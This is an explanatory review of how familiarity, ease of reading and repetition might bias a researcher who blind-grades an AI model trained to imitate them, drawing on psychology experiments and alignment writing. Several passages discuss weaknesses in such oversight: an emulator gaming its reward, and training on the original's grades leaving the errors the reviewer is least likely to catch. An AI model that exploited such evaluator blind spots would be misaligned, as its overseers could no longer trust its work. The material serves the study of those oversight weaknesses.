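# Processing fluency and familiarity in blind self-review

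## What blind self-review is, and how ease of reading can enter a judgement

Blind self-review is a way of grading an AI system that imitates a particular person. Developers train or prompt a language model, the emulator, to produce what a given researcher, the original, would write. The original then grades a batch of texts, some of them by the emulator, without knowing who or what wrote each one. Authorship is hidden for the same reason as in blind refereeing, so that knowing the author can't sway the grades.

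The original can still see the wording, though, and has written that way throughout their working life. Psychologists call the ease with which someone perceives, reads or understands something processing fluency. People tend to like and believe things more when they are easy to process. Text in one's own style should be easy to read, so the original may give an imitation a higher grade because it sounds right. The evidence on whether this happens, and how strongly, is scattered across social psychology and recent work on language models.

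### Why anyone would build an emulator

Much of the interest comes from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Carlsmith (2025) explains why in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems could do much of that work if people could trust the results, and an emulator is one kind of system they might trust.

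*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that researchers record their document histories, screens and meetings so that future models can imitate how they work and think. The hope is that a model which does what a human would do is less likely to game its reward than one that maximises human approval. The drawback is that imitation probably levels off at or below human ability, so the gain comes from running many fast copies. In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, made a related proposal called Cognitive Emulation. Its systems would copy human-like reasoning in general rather than a particular person's, and they would fail in human-like ways, which people have long practice in handling.

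In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject all six arguments they examine for the claim that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. They argue that training pushes such a system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they regard as a safe target. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* narrows the target to one individual, whose mind the system would gradually learn from behaviour. The post is less optimistic about the method, and says that imitation with very large neural networks is probably not safe by default. A commenter on the post also worried that machine learning is notoriously bad at handling cases unlike its training data. This worry applies to new research problems, since they are unlike the training data.

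*Project MIRI as a Service*, a forum post whose title refers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in the field, describes the simplest way to emulate a researcher. Everything the person has written is collected, the best available model is fine-tuned on it (trained further on this narrower material), and the process is repeated when a better model comes out. One commenter suggested judging such models by putting the same questions to the emulation and the researcher, checking how far their answers differ, and having the researcher rate how good a substitute the model is on several dimensions. Blind self-review adds blinding to the researcher's rating.

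### Why the original is the obvious judge

When the original has already answered a question, an evaluator can compare the emulator's answer with the original's. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, did this for 217 AI researchers. They gave models each researcher's papers on earlier topics, held back the papers on the most recent topic, and scored the models' reasoning against the introductions the researcher had written for the held-back papers. But an emulator is mainly useful for problems that the original has not yet worked on, and for those there is no paper to hold back. The original could write a fresh answer for comparison, but that would take the labour the emulator was meant to save, whereas reading and grading the emulator's answer takes much less work.

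Some research can be checked without relying on anyone's sense of good prose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers devise training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, with 28 experienced human researchers as a baseline, and public benchmarks could measure the improvement. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy when clear criteria are missing. Much of what a theorist writes is near the fuzzy end. Carlsmith calls the extreme case conceptual research, with philosophy as the paradigm. No experiment or proof can settle such work, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. If the work comes from an emulator of a theorist, the theorist is plausibly the person best placed to evaluate it.

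The theorist may still be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so approval on those tasks doesn't show that an output is correct. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers struggle to spot even when the mistakes are easy to fix. An original who checks for their own usual mistakes could therefore miss the emulator's. And if developers train the emulator on the original's grades, the errors that remain will mostly be those the original is least likely to catch.

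### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding hides who wrote the text, so the reviewer cannot favour a piece out of pride of authorship, or mark one down because a machine produced it, except by guessing. It does not change the vocabulary, the rhythm of the sentences, the favourite examples or the order of the argument. Gu and colleagues give the example of an author who habitually writes "feature manifold" where others would write "embedding space". Hiding that habit would require rewriting the text.

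*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a model of an individual scientist with three stores: passages from the scientist's papers, summaries of how their thinking changed over time, and a "persona schema" that records their concepts, reasoning patterns and style. The software loads the persona schema into the model's instructions before it handles the question or looks up any facts, so the scientist's style is in place whether or not the lookup finds the right evidence.

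A model can also come closer to an author's wording while following the author's reasoning less closely. Gu and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen-3-8B, on many scholars together, with a profile indicating whom to imitate. Its word overlap with the scholars' real introductions rose from 23.1 to 27.2 on a 100-point scale, but its score for following the author's characteristic logic fell from 3.44 to 2.59 out of 5. Training a separate version for each scholar barely changed either number. The sizes of these changes may not carry over to a strong emulator, because another language model awarded the logic scores and eight billion parameters is far below the largest systems.

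### Likeness and soundness

The original can grade a text for likeness ("Would I have written this?") or for soundness ("Is this right?"). Likeness is how closely the text resembles what the original would write, and soundness is how far the reasoning holds up, whoever wrote it and however it is worded. Suppose the original has long believed that a certain condition is sufficient when it is only necessary. A faithful emulator will repeat the mistake, so its text will be more like the original's work than a stranger's correction would be, even though the correction is right.

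*TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for models that simulate individual people, measures likeness in more than style. A judge model compares each generated reply with the person's real one on opinion, on logic and facts, and on style. Even the logic score measures agreement with the real reply, which the judge is instructed to treat as the gold standard, so a simulation that exactly reproduced a bad argument would get full marks.

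Familiar style is fair evidence of likeness. A text that the original would have written nearly always carries the original's vocabulary, and a stranger's text seldom does. Its value as evidence of soundness depends on a ratio:

P(familiar style | sound) ÷ P(familiar style | unsound)

The further this ratio is from 1, the more informative the style is. Before emulators existed, the ratio may well have been above 1 for a careful researcher, because prose in their own style was usually their own work, which they had presumably checked. An emulator writes everything in that style, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If 95% of its sound texts and 95% of its unsound texts read like the original, the ratio is 1 and the style doesn't help to distinguish them. In a batch that also includes other writers, the style can be slightly informative if the emulator reasons better than they do, because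 it identifies the better source, but it is still a poor substitute for checking the argument.

### How ease becomes a verdict

Feelings-as-information theory is the standard psychological account of how a reader, such as an original reading an imitation, might confuse the two questions. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore first developed it to explain how moods affect judgement. Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, and Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, extend it to the ease or difficulty of thinking.

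1. The original processes the text easily. A person's own history of exposure has a large effect here: recent or frequent contact with something, or with related material, makes it easier both to perceive and to understand.
2. The original feels the ease. The feeling is mildly pleasant, and experimenters have picked it up in people's reports of their mood and in the activity of the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile.
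3. The original makes something of the feeling. Ease from one source feels much like ease from another, and people notice the ease more reliably than they trace where it came from. The search for a cause is usually short. The question at hand brings a ready explanation to mind, and once one explanation fits, people rarely look for a second.
4. If no irrelevant cause comes to mind, the ease counts as information about the text. To a reader who wonders whether a claim is true, it suggests truth; to a reader who wonders whether a piece is good, quality or simple liking. A reader who does trace the ease to something irrelevant gives it less weight, as experiments on known sources of ease have found.

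Psychologists call the error in the last step misattribution, which means taking a feeling that has one cause as a sign of something else. Ease of reading is sometimes a valid sign of a coherent argument, because coherent arguments are easier to follow, but the inference goes wrong when the ease comes from the wording.

Ease can still influence an expert who is trying hard. People generally rely less on their feelings when they have the motivation and capacity to examine other evidence. But Schwarz reports a study by Wänke and Bless in which cues that made an argument easier to recall also made it more persuasive, and only among highly motivated readers. His explanation is that only people who care about the quality of an argument ask themselves how good it is, and they then take ease of recall as a sign that it is good. This would apply to a conscientious original, who also cares about quality.

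According to Schwarz, ease of reading influences judgement more when it varies from one item to the next than when every item is equally easy. It varies a lot in a review that mixes the emulator's texts with strangers' texts.

### Perceptual, conceptual and retrieval fluency

Perceptual fluency is how easily someone can make out the physical form of something, such as print. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, readers expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font. A review can easily deal with this by using the same font for every text.

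Conceptual fluency is how easily a reader grasps meaning. It depends on how complex a message is, whether it fits its context and what the reader already knows. A newcomer may need three readings to understand a compressed sentence about proxies and targets, while the person who coined the distinction may need only one. Typesetting can't remove that difference, and of the three kinds of fluency, this one poses the main risk to blind self-review.

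Retrieval fluency is ease in bringing things to mind. In a classic 1991 study, Schwarz and his collaborators asked people to recall either 6 or 12 examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour, and then to rate how assertive they were. With 6 examples, people who had recalled assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than people who had recalled unassertive ones. With 12, the order reversed. People who recalled 12 assertive acts had twice as much evidence of assertiveness, but they struggled to find the last few examples and seem to have concluded that they were not so assertive. The researchers checked whether the extra examples were worse and found that they were not. The groups were very small, with only 9 or 10 people each, but the same pattern appeared in later studies of bicycle use, investment funds and the popularity of Tony Blair.

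A follow-up compared thinking of examples with reading them. People who came up with their own examples were swayed more by a few than by many, whereas people who read someone else's list were swayed more by a longer one. Reviewers both read the arguments on the page and try to think of objections. Schwarz describes studies in which people tried to list many reasons why a past event might have turned out differently. They found this hard and ended up more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable. By analogy, asking a reviewer for ten objections might leave them more confident in an argument than asking for two, so an instruction to try harder to find fault may not be neutral.

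### The prediction for a reviewer who does not notice

Suppose two texts make the same argument equally well, one in the original's manner and the other in a stranger's. The theory predicts that an original who does not notice the resemblance will grade the first as sounder, and that other experts, who lack the same exposure, will show a smaller preference or none. The original can try to discount the ease of reading only after noticing the resemblance that might explain it. Blinding makes this harder because it hides the label ("this is an imitation of you") that would explain the ease.

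This prediction could be wrong for several reasons. The original might check each step so closely that ease of reading doesn't affect the judgement. Recognition (correctly identifying a text as one's own) might be so common that few imitations go undetected. People might also hold their own manner to a harsher standard, or find a near-miss imitation grating. Noticing wouldn't guarantee a fair grade either, since the original would still have to guess how much to subtract. The theory predicts the direction of the error but not its size.

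### Surprisal and perplexity

Testing the prediction calls for some number that stands for how familiar a text is. The usual candidates come from language models, which assign a probability to each next word given the words before it. (Strictly they work on tokens, which may be parts of words; the example below treats each word as one token.) The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of that probability:

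surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm, here 2, raised to the average surprisal per token, so low perplexity means predictable text.

Here is a five-word sentence with invented probabilities under a general model and under the same model after fine-tuning on the original's papers.

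| Word | General model | Surprisal (bits) | Tuned model | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/64 | 6 |
| fail | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| under | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| heavy | 1/32 | 5 | 1/8 | 3 |
| optimisation | 1/256 | 8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **6** | | **3** |
| **Perplexity** | | **2⁶ = 64** | | **2³ = 8** |

For the same sentence, the general model's average uncertainty at each word is equivalent to a choice among 64 equally likely candidates, and the tuned model's is equivalent to a choice among 8. Surprisal depends on both the text and the model, just as ease of reading depends on both the text and the reader.

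How predictable a model rates a text need not match how easily the original author reads it. A general model will assign low probability to the author's favourite phrases, although the author reads them easily. A tuned model comes closer, but its training data contain what the author published and don't show what they read, said in seminars or have since come to dislike. A phrase from an abandoned early paper could therefore score as highly predictable even though the author now dislikes it. Neither model's score accounts for a reader's tiredness, or for the difficulty of following an argument whose ninth sentence depends on a definition in the second.

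Perplexity is an even worse guide to whether an argument is sound. Suppose someone changes "necessary" to "sufficient" in a 200-word paragraph, which raises the surprisal of that word by 5 bits and leaves the other words' surprisal the same. The change may ruin the argument, but it raises the average surprisal by only 0.025 bits per word and the perplexity by less than 2%.

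## Liking what has been met before, from nonsense words to one's own unrecognised voice

In the mere-exposure effect, people like something more because they have encountered it before, even though the earlier encounters brought no reward and taught them nothing about its merits. This can happen even when there is almost nothing to judge, as in the best-known experiments, which used nonsense words and invented written characters. Other experiments used people's own voices, either disguised or mixed unannounced with other recordings, and are much closer to blind self-review.

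### Zajonc's words, characters and faces

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested 72 people with twelve seven-letter nonsense words. Each person saw some of the words once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two not at all. Each time a word appeared, they saw it for about two seconds and repeated it aloud after the experimenter. Zajonc rotated the words across people so that each word was used equally often at every frequency. He then told people that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good).

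People guessed more favourable meanings for the words they had seen more often. But they had practised saying those words, and might have preferred the ones they could now pronounce. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at. He then used yearbook photographs of men and asked people how much they might like each man.

| Material | Mean rating, never seen | Mean rating, seen 25 times | Items that did better when seen often |
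|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The neutral point on the scale was 3, so people rated things they had never seen as slightly bad and things they had seen 25 times as slightly good.

For the words and characters, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures to a word someone has already met 1,000 times add almost nothing, because on a logarithmic scale they cover only about 0.3% of the distance between 1 exposure and 25. By the same reasoning, what an original reads during the review itself should hardly matter compared with the years of writing and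 rereading beforehand.

Zajonc thought that people and animals are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad follows. In a fourth experiment he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and found that the response to a nonsense word shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight presentations. A stranger's paragraph is unlikely to alarm a researcher, so ease of processing seems the more plausible explanation for why people like familiar prose.

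However, the original has never seen an emulator's text before, though it has met the style many times. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) cite a 1983 experiment by Gordon and Holyoak in which liking also rose for new items that resembled familiar ones, and they found a similar effect in their own work. An older experiment suggests that liking spreads only partly to similar items. In the 1930s, Abraham Maslow showed people fifteen paintings on four successive days, and six days later mixed them with fifteen unseen paintings by the same artists. People preferred the paintings they had already seen, so familiarity with an artist's style evidently increased liking less than familiarity with the painting itself. Zajonc, who describes the study, warns that experiments of that period were loosely controlled.

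### How large and how dependable the effect is

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring that figure shows that exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. That is enough to shift an average, but any single rating depends mostly on other things.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles relating liking to the number of exposures. They found that liking first rises and then falls as exposures increase, forming an inverted U. The pattern held for everything people looked at, but not for things they heard. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after seeing the whole set.

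Some recent attempts have found no effect. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces a varying number of times, waited five to ten minutes, and then rated those faces and 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference to liking in either age group, and the researchers reported substantial evidence against an effect. The ratings could detect a preference, because both groups liked younger faces more. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a photograph. They also raise the possibility of a decline effect, in which a result shrinks as researchers test it more widely. Zajonc's weakest result was also for faces.

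The effect is modest and sometimes fails to appear even with simple materials. The 0.26 figure is a rough guide to laboratory results, and the effect may be smaller when an original grades an imitation.

### Why familiar things gain more in mixed company

According to Mrkva and Van Boven's *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (2020), Bornstein's meta-analysis found a moderate effect in experiments that interleaved many different items and no significant effect in those that presented only one item at a time. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U under both arrangements, so interleaving may not be essential.

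That comparison concerns how people first meet the items, but in a blind review the mixing happens later, when the original gives the grades. In 2009, Alice Dechêne and colleagues tested this kind of mixing by having some people rate a list of old and new items after the exposure phase, while others rated only old items. Repetition raised liking in the mixed list, but people who rated only old items liked them no more than a control group did. Presumably the old items were equally easy to process in both lists, but people noticed the ease only when the list also contained harder items. This fits Schwarz's observation that ease influences judgement more when it varies from item to item.

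Mrkva and Van Boven offer a different explanation, that people like frequent items because they are more salient, meaning that they stand out from the items around them. They compared published experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking for those characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they had appeared 243 times. Differences between laboratories could explain some of this variation, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure separately. Items shown nine times were liked better when the other items had appeared fewer than nine times. Absolute exposure had no significant effect.

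On either explanation, a review that sets own-sounding texts beside other people's is close to ideal for producing the bias, because differences in how easily the texts read will match differences in authorship. A batch of only the emulator's texts should weaken the effect, but it would not show how the emulator compares with anyone else. The proportion of familiar texts also matters. Mrkva and Van Boven point out that a single new item among many familiar ones attracts attention because it is the odd one out. If nineteen texts in a batch of twenty sound like the original, the stranger's text may stand out.

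The two explanations lead to different predictions about weak texts. If ease simply feels good, a familiar style should help every text a little. But according to Mrkva and Van Boven, salience also makes opinions more extreme, which works against the gain in liking when people already dislike something. They use this to explain why exposure helps neutral and pleasant things more than unpleasant ones. An original who can already see that an imitation is bad might therefore give it no credit for sounding right. The bias would then be largest for passable or good texts, which are also the ones where a reviewer most needs help judging whether the text is sound.

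### Recognising the source and allowing for it

People who know why something feels familiar may be able to correct for that feeling. In 1992 Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino compared pictures shown for 5 milliseconds, too briefly for people to recognise later, with pictures shown for 500 milliseconds. Repetition increased liking more for the briefly shown pictures. They proposed that people who remember seeing a picture attribute some of the ease of processing it to the earlier viewing, and discount that ease when judging how much they like it. In 1994 they tested this by changing whether people believed they had seen the pictures before. Familiarity increased liking less when people believed they had.

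In 1989, Larry Jacoby and colleagues found a similar effect on judgements of fame. People read a list of non-famous names and were told that nobody on it was famous. They then judged which names were famous in a longer list, which mixed the old names with new non-famous names and the names of celebrities. Anyone who remembered a name from the first list could rule it out, and people tested straight away did this well. People tested a day later had forgotten where they had seen many of the names, but the names still felt familiar, and they were more likely to call an old non-famous name famous than a new one.

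An original in a blind review resembles the people tested a day later, in that the wording feels familiar and nothing on the page explains why. The analogy is imperfect because those people had encountered the names before and could in principle have remembered doing so, whereas the original has never encountered the emulator's text.

It is doubtful, though, that exposure reliably increases liking more for things people don't recognise. Mrkva and Van Boven cite four studies from 2003 to 2013 that suggest exposure effects are smaller, or absent, when people are unaware of the exposure. Montoya and colleagues don't support the claim either. They examined recognition and familiarity along with liking, and concluded that existing models of the effect, including one that involves discounting, don't adequately account for their findings. The doubt applies less to the false-fame result, which concerns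 people who have forgotten a source rather than people who never consciously saw the item. But that result supports only the narrower claim that people can correct a judgement when they remember a reason to.

Asking about authorship during the review could also change the grades. Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019), in *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, regard the mere exposure effect as robust after incidental exposure but unclear when people are also making deliberate memory judgements. Putting the question "Did you write this?" beside each grade would require such a judgement, so any advantage the original gains from familiarity would be less certain.

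Asking for reasons may help more. Students saw pictures for 40 milliseconds each and later chose between an old picture and a new one. They preferred pictures they had seen three or five times in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Other students had to choose and then point to the quarter of the picture that made it more pleasant, and they showed no preference for old pictures. Looking for a particular good feature seems to stop people relying on how easily they take in the whole. An original who has to mark each step of an argument might be protected in the same way, although a briefly seen picture is very different from an argument in one's own words.

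### Judging one's own voice unawares

Experiments on how people judge disguised samples of their own behaviour are older than Zajonc's. In the 1930s the psychologist Werner Wolff collected samples of people's expressive behaviour, including voice recordings, handwriting and retellings of a story. He later asked the same people to describe the personality behind each sample in a set that included their own. They usually failed to recognise their own samples, and their judgements of them tended to be unusually strong and often flattering. Huntley repeated and extended the work in 1940.

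Wippler-De Bruin (1972), in *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "Wolff-phenomenon"*, reviewed this research and reproduced the effect with distorted handwriting. Extraversion had no clear linear relationship with how favourably people judged themselves. In Wippler-De Bruin's account of Huntley's view, people are most generous when they half recognise a sample as their own, and become more moderate when they fully recognise it, for fear of seeming pretentious. If that is right, the risk in a blind review comes from an imitation that feels vaguely personal to whoever is being imitated without prompting the thought "that's me". However, the early experiments asked about personality, so a flattering description of the person behind a retold story isn't evidence that the judge thought the story was well told.

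Hughes and Harrison (2013), in *I like my voice better*, had 80 men and women rate the attractiveness of recorded voices without telling them that their own were included. The speakers counted from one to ten, and each participant heard three samples of their own voice, according to Newswise's *Hate the Sound of Your Voice*. Participants rated their own voices higher than they rated other people's. They also rated their own voices higher than other people did. The second comparison is more useful because it rules out the possibility that the participants just had attractive voices.

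People who know that a recording is their own often react differently. Susan Hughes, the study's first author, told Nemo (2021), in *Why the Sound of Your Voice Makes You Cringe*, that people are often bothered by such recordings and think they sound high-pitched or awkward. She was describing everyday life, and the blind experiment had no comparison group who knew which voice was theirs. Still, her observation suggests that an original's reaction to work labelled as their own is a poor guide to how they will grade it blind.

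Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices*, replicated both of Hughes and Harrison's results with recordings of numbers, vowels and words. In a second experiment, they altered people's own voices, making some versions 10 decibels louder or quieter and shifting others up or down in pitch by 20 hertz. Participants found the unaltered recordings and the versions with changed loudness more attractive than the pitch-shifted ones, and also more like themselves. This is what one would expect if a close imitation benefits more than a rough one. But pitch-shifting may also make a voice sound odd, which could have lowered both ratings.

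Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch (2020) ran the voice experiment closest to blind self-review, reported in *My English sounds better than yours*. They recorded 24 German women reading 60 English sentences, then used software to lower the pitch and resonances of each recording until the speaker sounded male. This hid the speaker's identity but kept her accent, much as removing a byline hides the author but leaves the prose unchanged. Four to eight weeks later, each woman heard her own disguised sentences mixed with those of three other learners. She rated how well each sentence was pronounced, from 1 (well) to 6 (poorly), so the ratings measured correctness more than appeal.

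The women gave their own sentences an average of 2.09, which was better than the 2.59 they gave other people's. The researchers had put one speaker from each quarter of the ability range in each group of four. Half a point was about the difference between one quarter and the next, so an average speaker would place herself ahead of three out of four learners. Real differences in accent can't explain the gap, because the women rated their own recordings better than other listeners rated the same recordings. Carelessness can't explain it either, because when the women judged other people, all of them ranked the best or second-best speaker first, and 18 of the 24 reproduced the expert ranking exactly.

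Only three women said afterwards that they had recognised themselves, and leaving them out didn't change the result. But when the researchers asked how much each voice sounded like their own, the women rated their own disguised voices as clearly more similar than the others (2.00 against 3.25, where 1 meant "a lot"). So they could hear a resemblance when asked, even though most hadn't realised the voice was theirs. Listeners also gave better pronunciation marks to other learners whose voices they found unusually similar to their own. This last finding bears most directly on emulators, since it shows somebody else's work benefiting from its resemblance to the judge's.

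### Exposure, self-enhancement or a shared standard

Mere exposure is an obvious explanation for these results, because people hear their own voice more often than any other. The main rival explanation is self-enhancement, the tendency to judge oneself and one's own things more favourably than other people would. It might operate without conscious recognition. Huntley thought that people's striving for self-esteem could work automatically, without their being able to report it. Wippler-De Bruin presents a behaviourist account alongside this one, in which a series of unfamiliar samples makes people slightly uneasy and their own sample reassures them. Today this would be called mere exposure in a set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar samples.

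*Mechanism underlying the self-enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation* (2020) describes an experiment that added a friend's voice to separate the effects of familiarity and self-positivity. It reports that people favoured their own voices whether or not they recognised them, but favoured a friend's voice only if they recognised it. People who showed a stronger positive bias towards themselves on a separate task also favoured their own voices more, but that bias did not predict how much they favoured a friend's. The researchers concluded that familiarity and self-positivity both contribute.

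The results for the friend's voice are hard to explain by exposure alone. A friend's voice is familiar, so even people who didn't recognise it should have liked it somewhat more. Under the discounting theory, they should have favoured it the most. People who did recognise the friend may have been expressing affection. Exposure could still explain part of the preference for one's own voice, since people hear themselves far more than they hear any friend. The similar-sounding strangers in Mitterer's experiment don't settle whether it does, because people who think well of themselves may also think well of whatever resembles them.

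Exposure and self-enhancement both predict that the original writer will grade a good imitation more generously. They differ about a colleague who has read and edited the original writer's drafts for twenty years. The colleague should favour the imitation too if exposure is responsible, but not if self-enhancement is.

Mitterer's experiment can also be explained without liking or pride. German learners often blur the vowels of "bet" and "bat". A learner who has half learnt the difference will tend to produce a slightly wrong vowel and also to accept it as right, because she is comparing it with a mental model that has the same flaw. The researchers suggest that a learner's own accent may shape her target in this way. An original who mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one is in the same position, and will approve an emulator's copy of the mistake because the original agrees with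 it. Rewriting the text in neutral prose would remove the familiar style, but the original would still accept the error. Another person would have to catch it, much as Mitterer and colleagues think that learners need correction from outside.

### Decades of one's own phrasing

The inverted U raises the possibility that the original is tired of their own style. Laboratory exposures usually number in the tens and occasionally the hundreds, whereas an author may have written, reread and corrected a favourite construction thousands of times. Nobody has measured a curve that far out, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that liking peaks at 256 exposures and falls evenly on either side on a logarithmic scale. The original would then like a stranger's phrase they had met 16 times, four doublings short of the peak, as much as one of their own they had met 4,096 times, four doublings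 past it. They would prefer their own phrase if they had met it 2,000 times, and the stranger's if they had met their own 8,000 times. The direction of the bias would depend on where the peak is, which is unknown for prose.

A simple decline in liking is less likely for several reasons. An author's exposures are spread over years and across different sentences, while laboratory exposures often take place in a single session. An emulator's sentences are also new, even if their elements are familiar. It is also unclear which of Montoya and colleagues' curves applies, because a reader takes in a sentence by eye but gets much of its effect from meaning and rhythm. The voice results are more direct evidence against boredom, because people in these experiments still preferred their own voices after hearing themselves speak all their lives. However, voices are sounds, and Montoya and colleagues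 did not find the inverted U for sounds.

Authors also rehearse their phrases mentally while writing, and this may matter more than seeing them on the page. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments with letters, pronounceable non-words and abstract images. In all six, liking for repeated items rose more when people rehearsed them mentally. The result challenges the standard account, in which people simply mistake perceptual ease for liking. It also suggests that authors may like their own phrasing more than their readers do, even readers who have seen it just as often.

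It is uncertain how much of this applies to argumentative prose. Zajonc's participants had little besides familiarity to go on when they guessed whether a made-up adjective meant something good. A reviewer can also check definitions and test inferences, so any feeling of ease is only one influence on the judgment. Mitterer's listeners also had real evidence and used it well when judging other people, yet they still rated their own speech half a point better on a question about correctness. But a spoken sentence takes only a few seconds to judge, and a speaker can't defend an accent with reasons. An argument makes claims that a reader can accept or reject, and none of these experiments asked participants whether what they saw or heard was true.

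## Taking ease for truth and for good work

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of sixty plausible statements on a seven-point scale, then rate two more lists two and four weeks later. Most of each list was new, but some statements appeared on all three, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. The rise was much the same for true and false statements. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, in which people believe a statement more because they have encountered it before.

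### How large the effect is

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies of how repeating a statement affects whether people judge it to be true. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 standard deviations between its first and second appearance. Repeated statements were also rated about half a standard deviation truer than new ones in the same test.

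Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found fewer small studies with weak or negative results than expected, which suggests that some were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they call small but robust. Results varied a lot between studies, and the study features they coded explained only about 37% of that variation.

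The wording does not seem to have to match, which matters because an emulator is more likely to restate the original's claims than to repeat the original's sentences. Paraphrased statements gained 0.63 standard deviations and verbatim ones 0.36, though the difference was not significant and only 16 of the 366 results involved paraphrase. Opinions and marketing claims gained about as much as trivia did, which is relevant to conceptual research because its readers often have nothing to look up.

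How a statement was first presented also made a difference. Statements with a cue that they were true gained 0.70 in credibility, those with no cue gained 0.43, and those with a cue that they were false ended up slightly less credible than new ones. The gap between the first two figures disappeared in one of the sensitivity checks. Originals have mostly encountered their own claims as ones they were willing to put their name to, which is presumably closest to seeing them with a cue that they were true.

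The average effect of repetition across thousands of people is a poor guide to its effect on one reviewer. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 truth judgements in two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days. They found that people differed substantially in how far repetition swayed them, and that these differences were stable enough to look like a trait. A particular reviewer could be nearly immune or unusually susceptible. Neither intelligence nor thinking style helps to predict which, according to Brashier and Marsh (2020) in *Judging Truth*. The reviewer's certainty is no guide either, since Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) report in *The illusory certainty* that repetition makes people more confident in their verdicts as well as more inclined to say "true".

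### When the reader knows the right answer

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made falsehoods more believable even to people who knew the correct fact. Researchers had long assumed that the effect needed ambiguity, and that anyone who knew the answer would use it. Participants in the study read false statements about well-known matters (one credited Newton with the theory of relativity) and about obscure ones. They then rated the truth of these and of new statements, and finally took a quiz to check which facts they knew.

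Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people arrive at an answer. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease settles the matter, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither does. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they accept a false statement is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If ease comes first, it is

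F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Whether an expert consults knowledge or ease first matters a great deal. In an invented example, an expert retrieves the right fact 90% of the time and guesses "true" half the time when stuck, and familiarity raises F, the probability of judging a statement true by its ease, from 0.1 to 0.3. The expert's acceptance of false statements then rises from 5.5% to 6.5% if knowledge comes first, but from 14.5% to 33.5% if ease comes first.

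*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes the 2015 conclusion that the ease-first model fits the data better. The earlier knowledge-first model had parameters that couldn't be estimated separately from the data, and it assumed that people detect a falsehood as readily as they confirm a truth. After the researchers fixed both problems, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. The researchers then tested 198 people on statements that included wildly implausible falsehoods, for which the models make very different predictions. Repetition raised acceptance of those falsehoods by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements, and the knowledge-first model fitted much better. In a second experiment, hints that brought the relevant fact to mind made people more accurate but did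 not shrink the effect of repetition.

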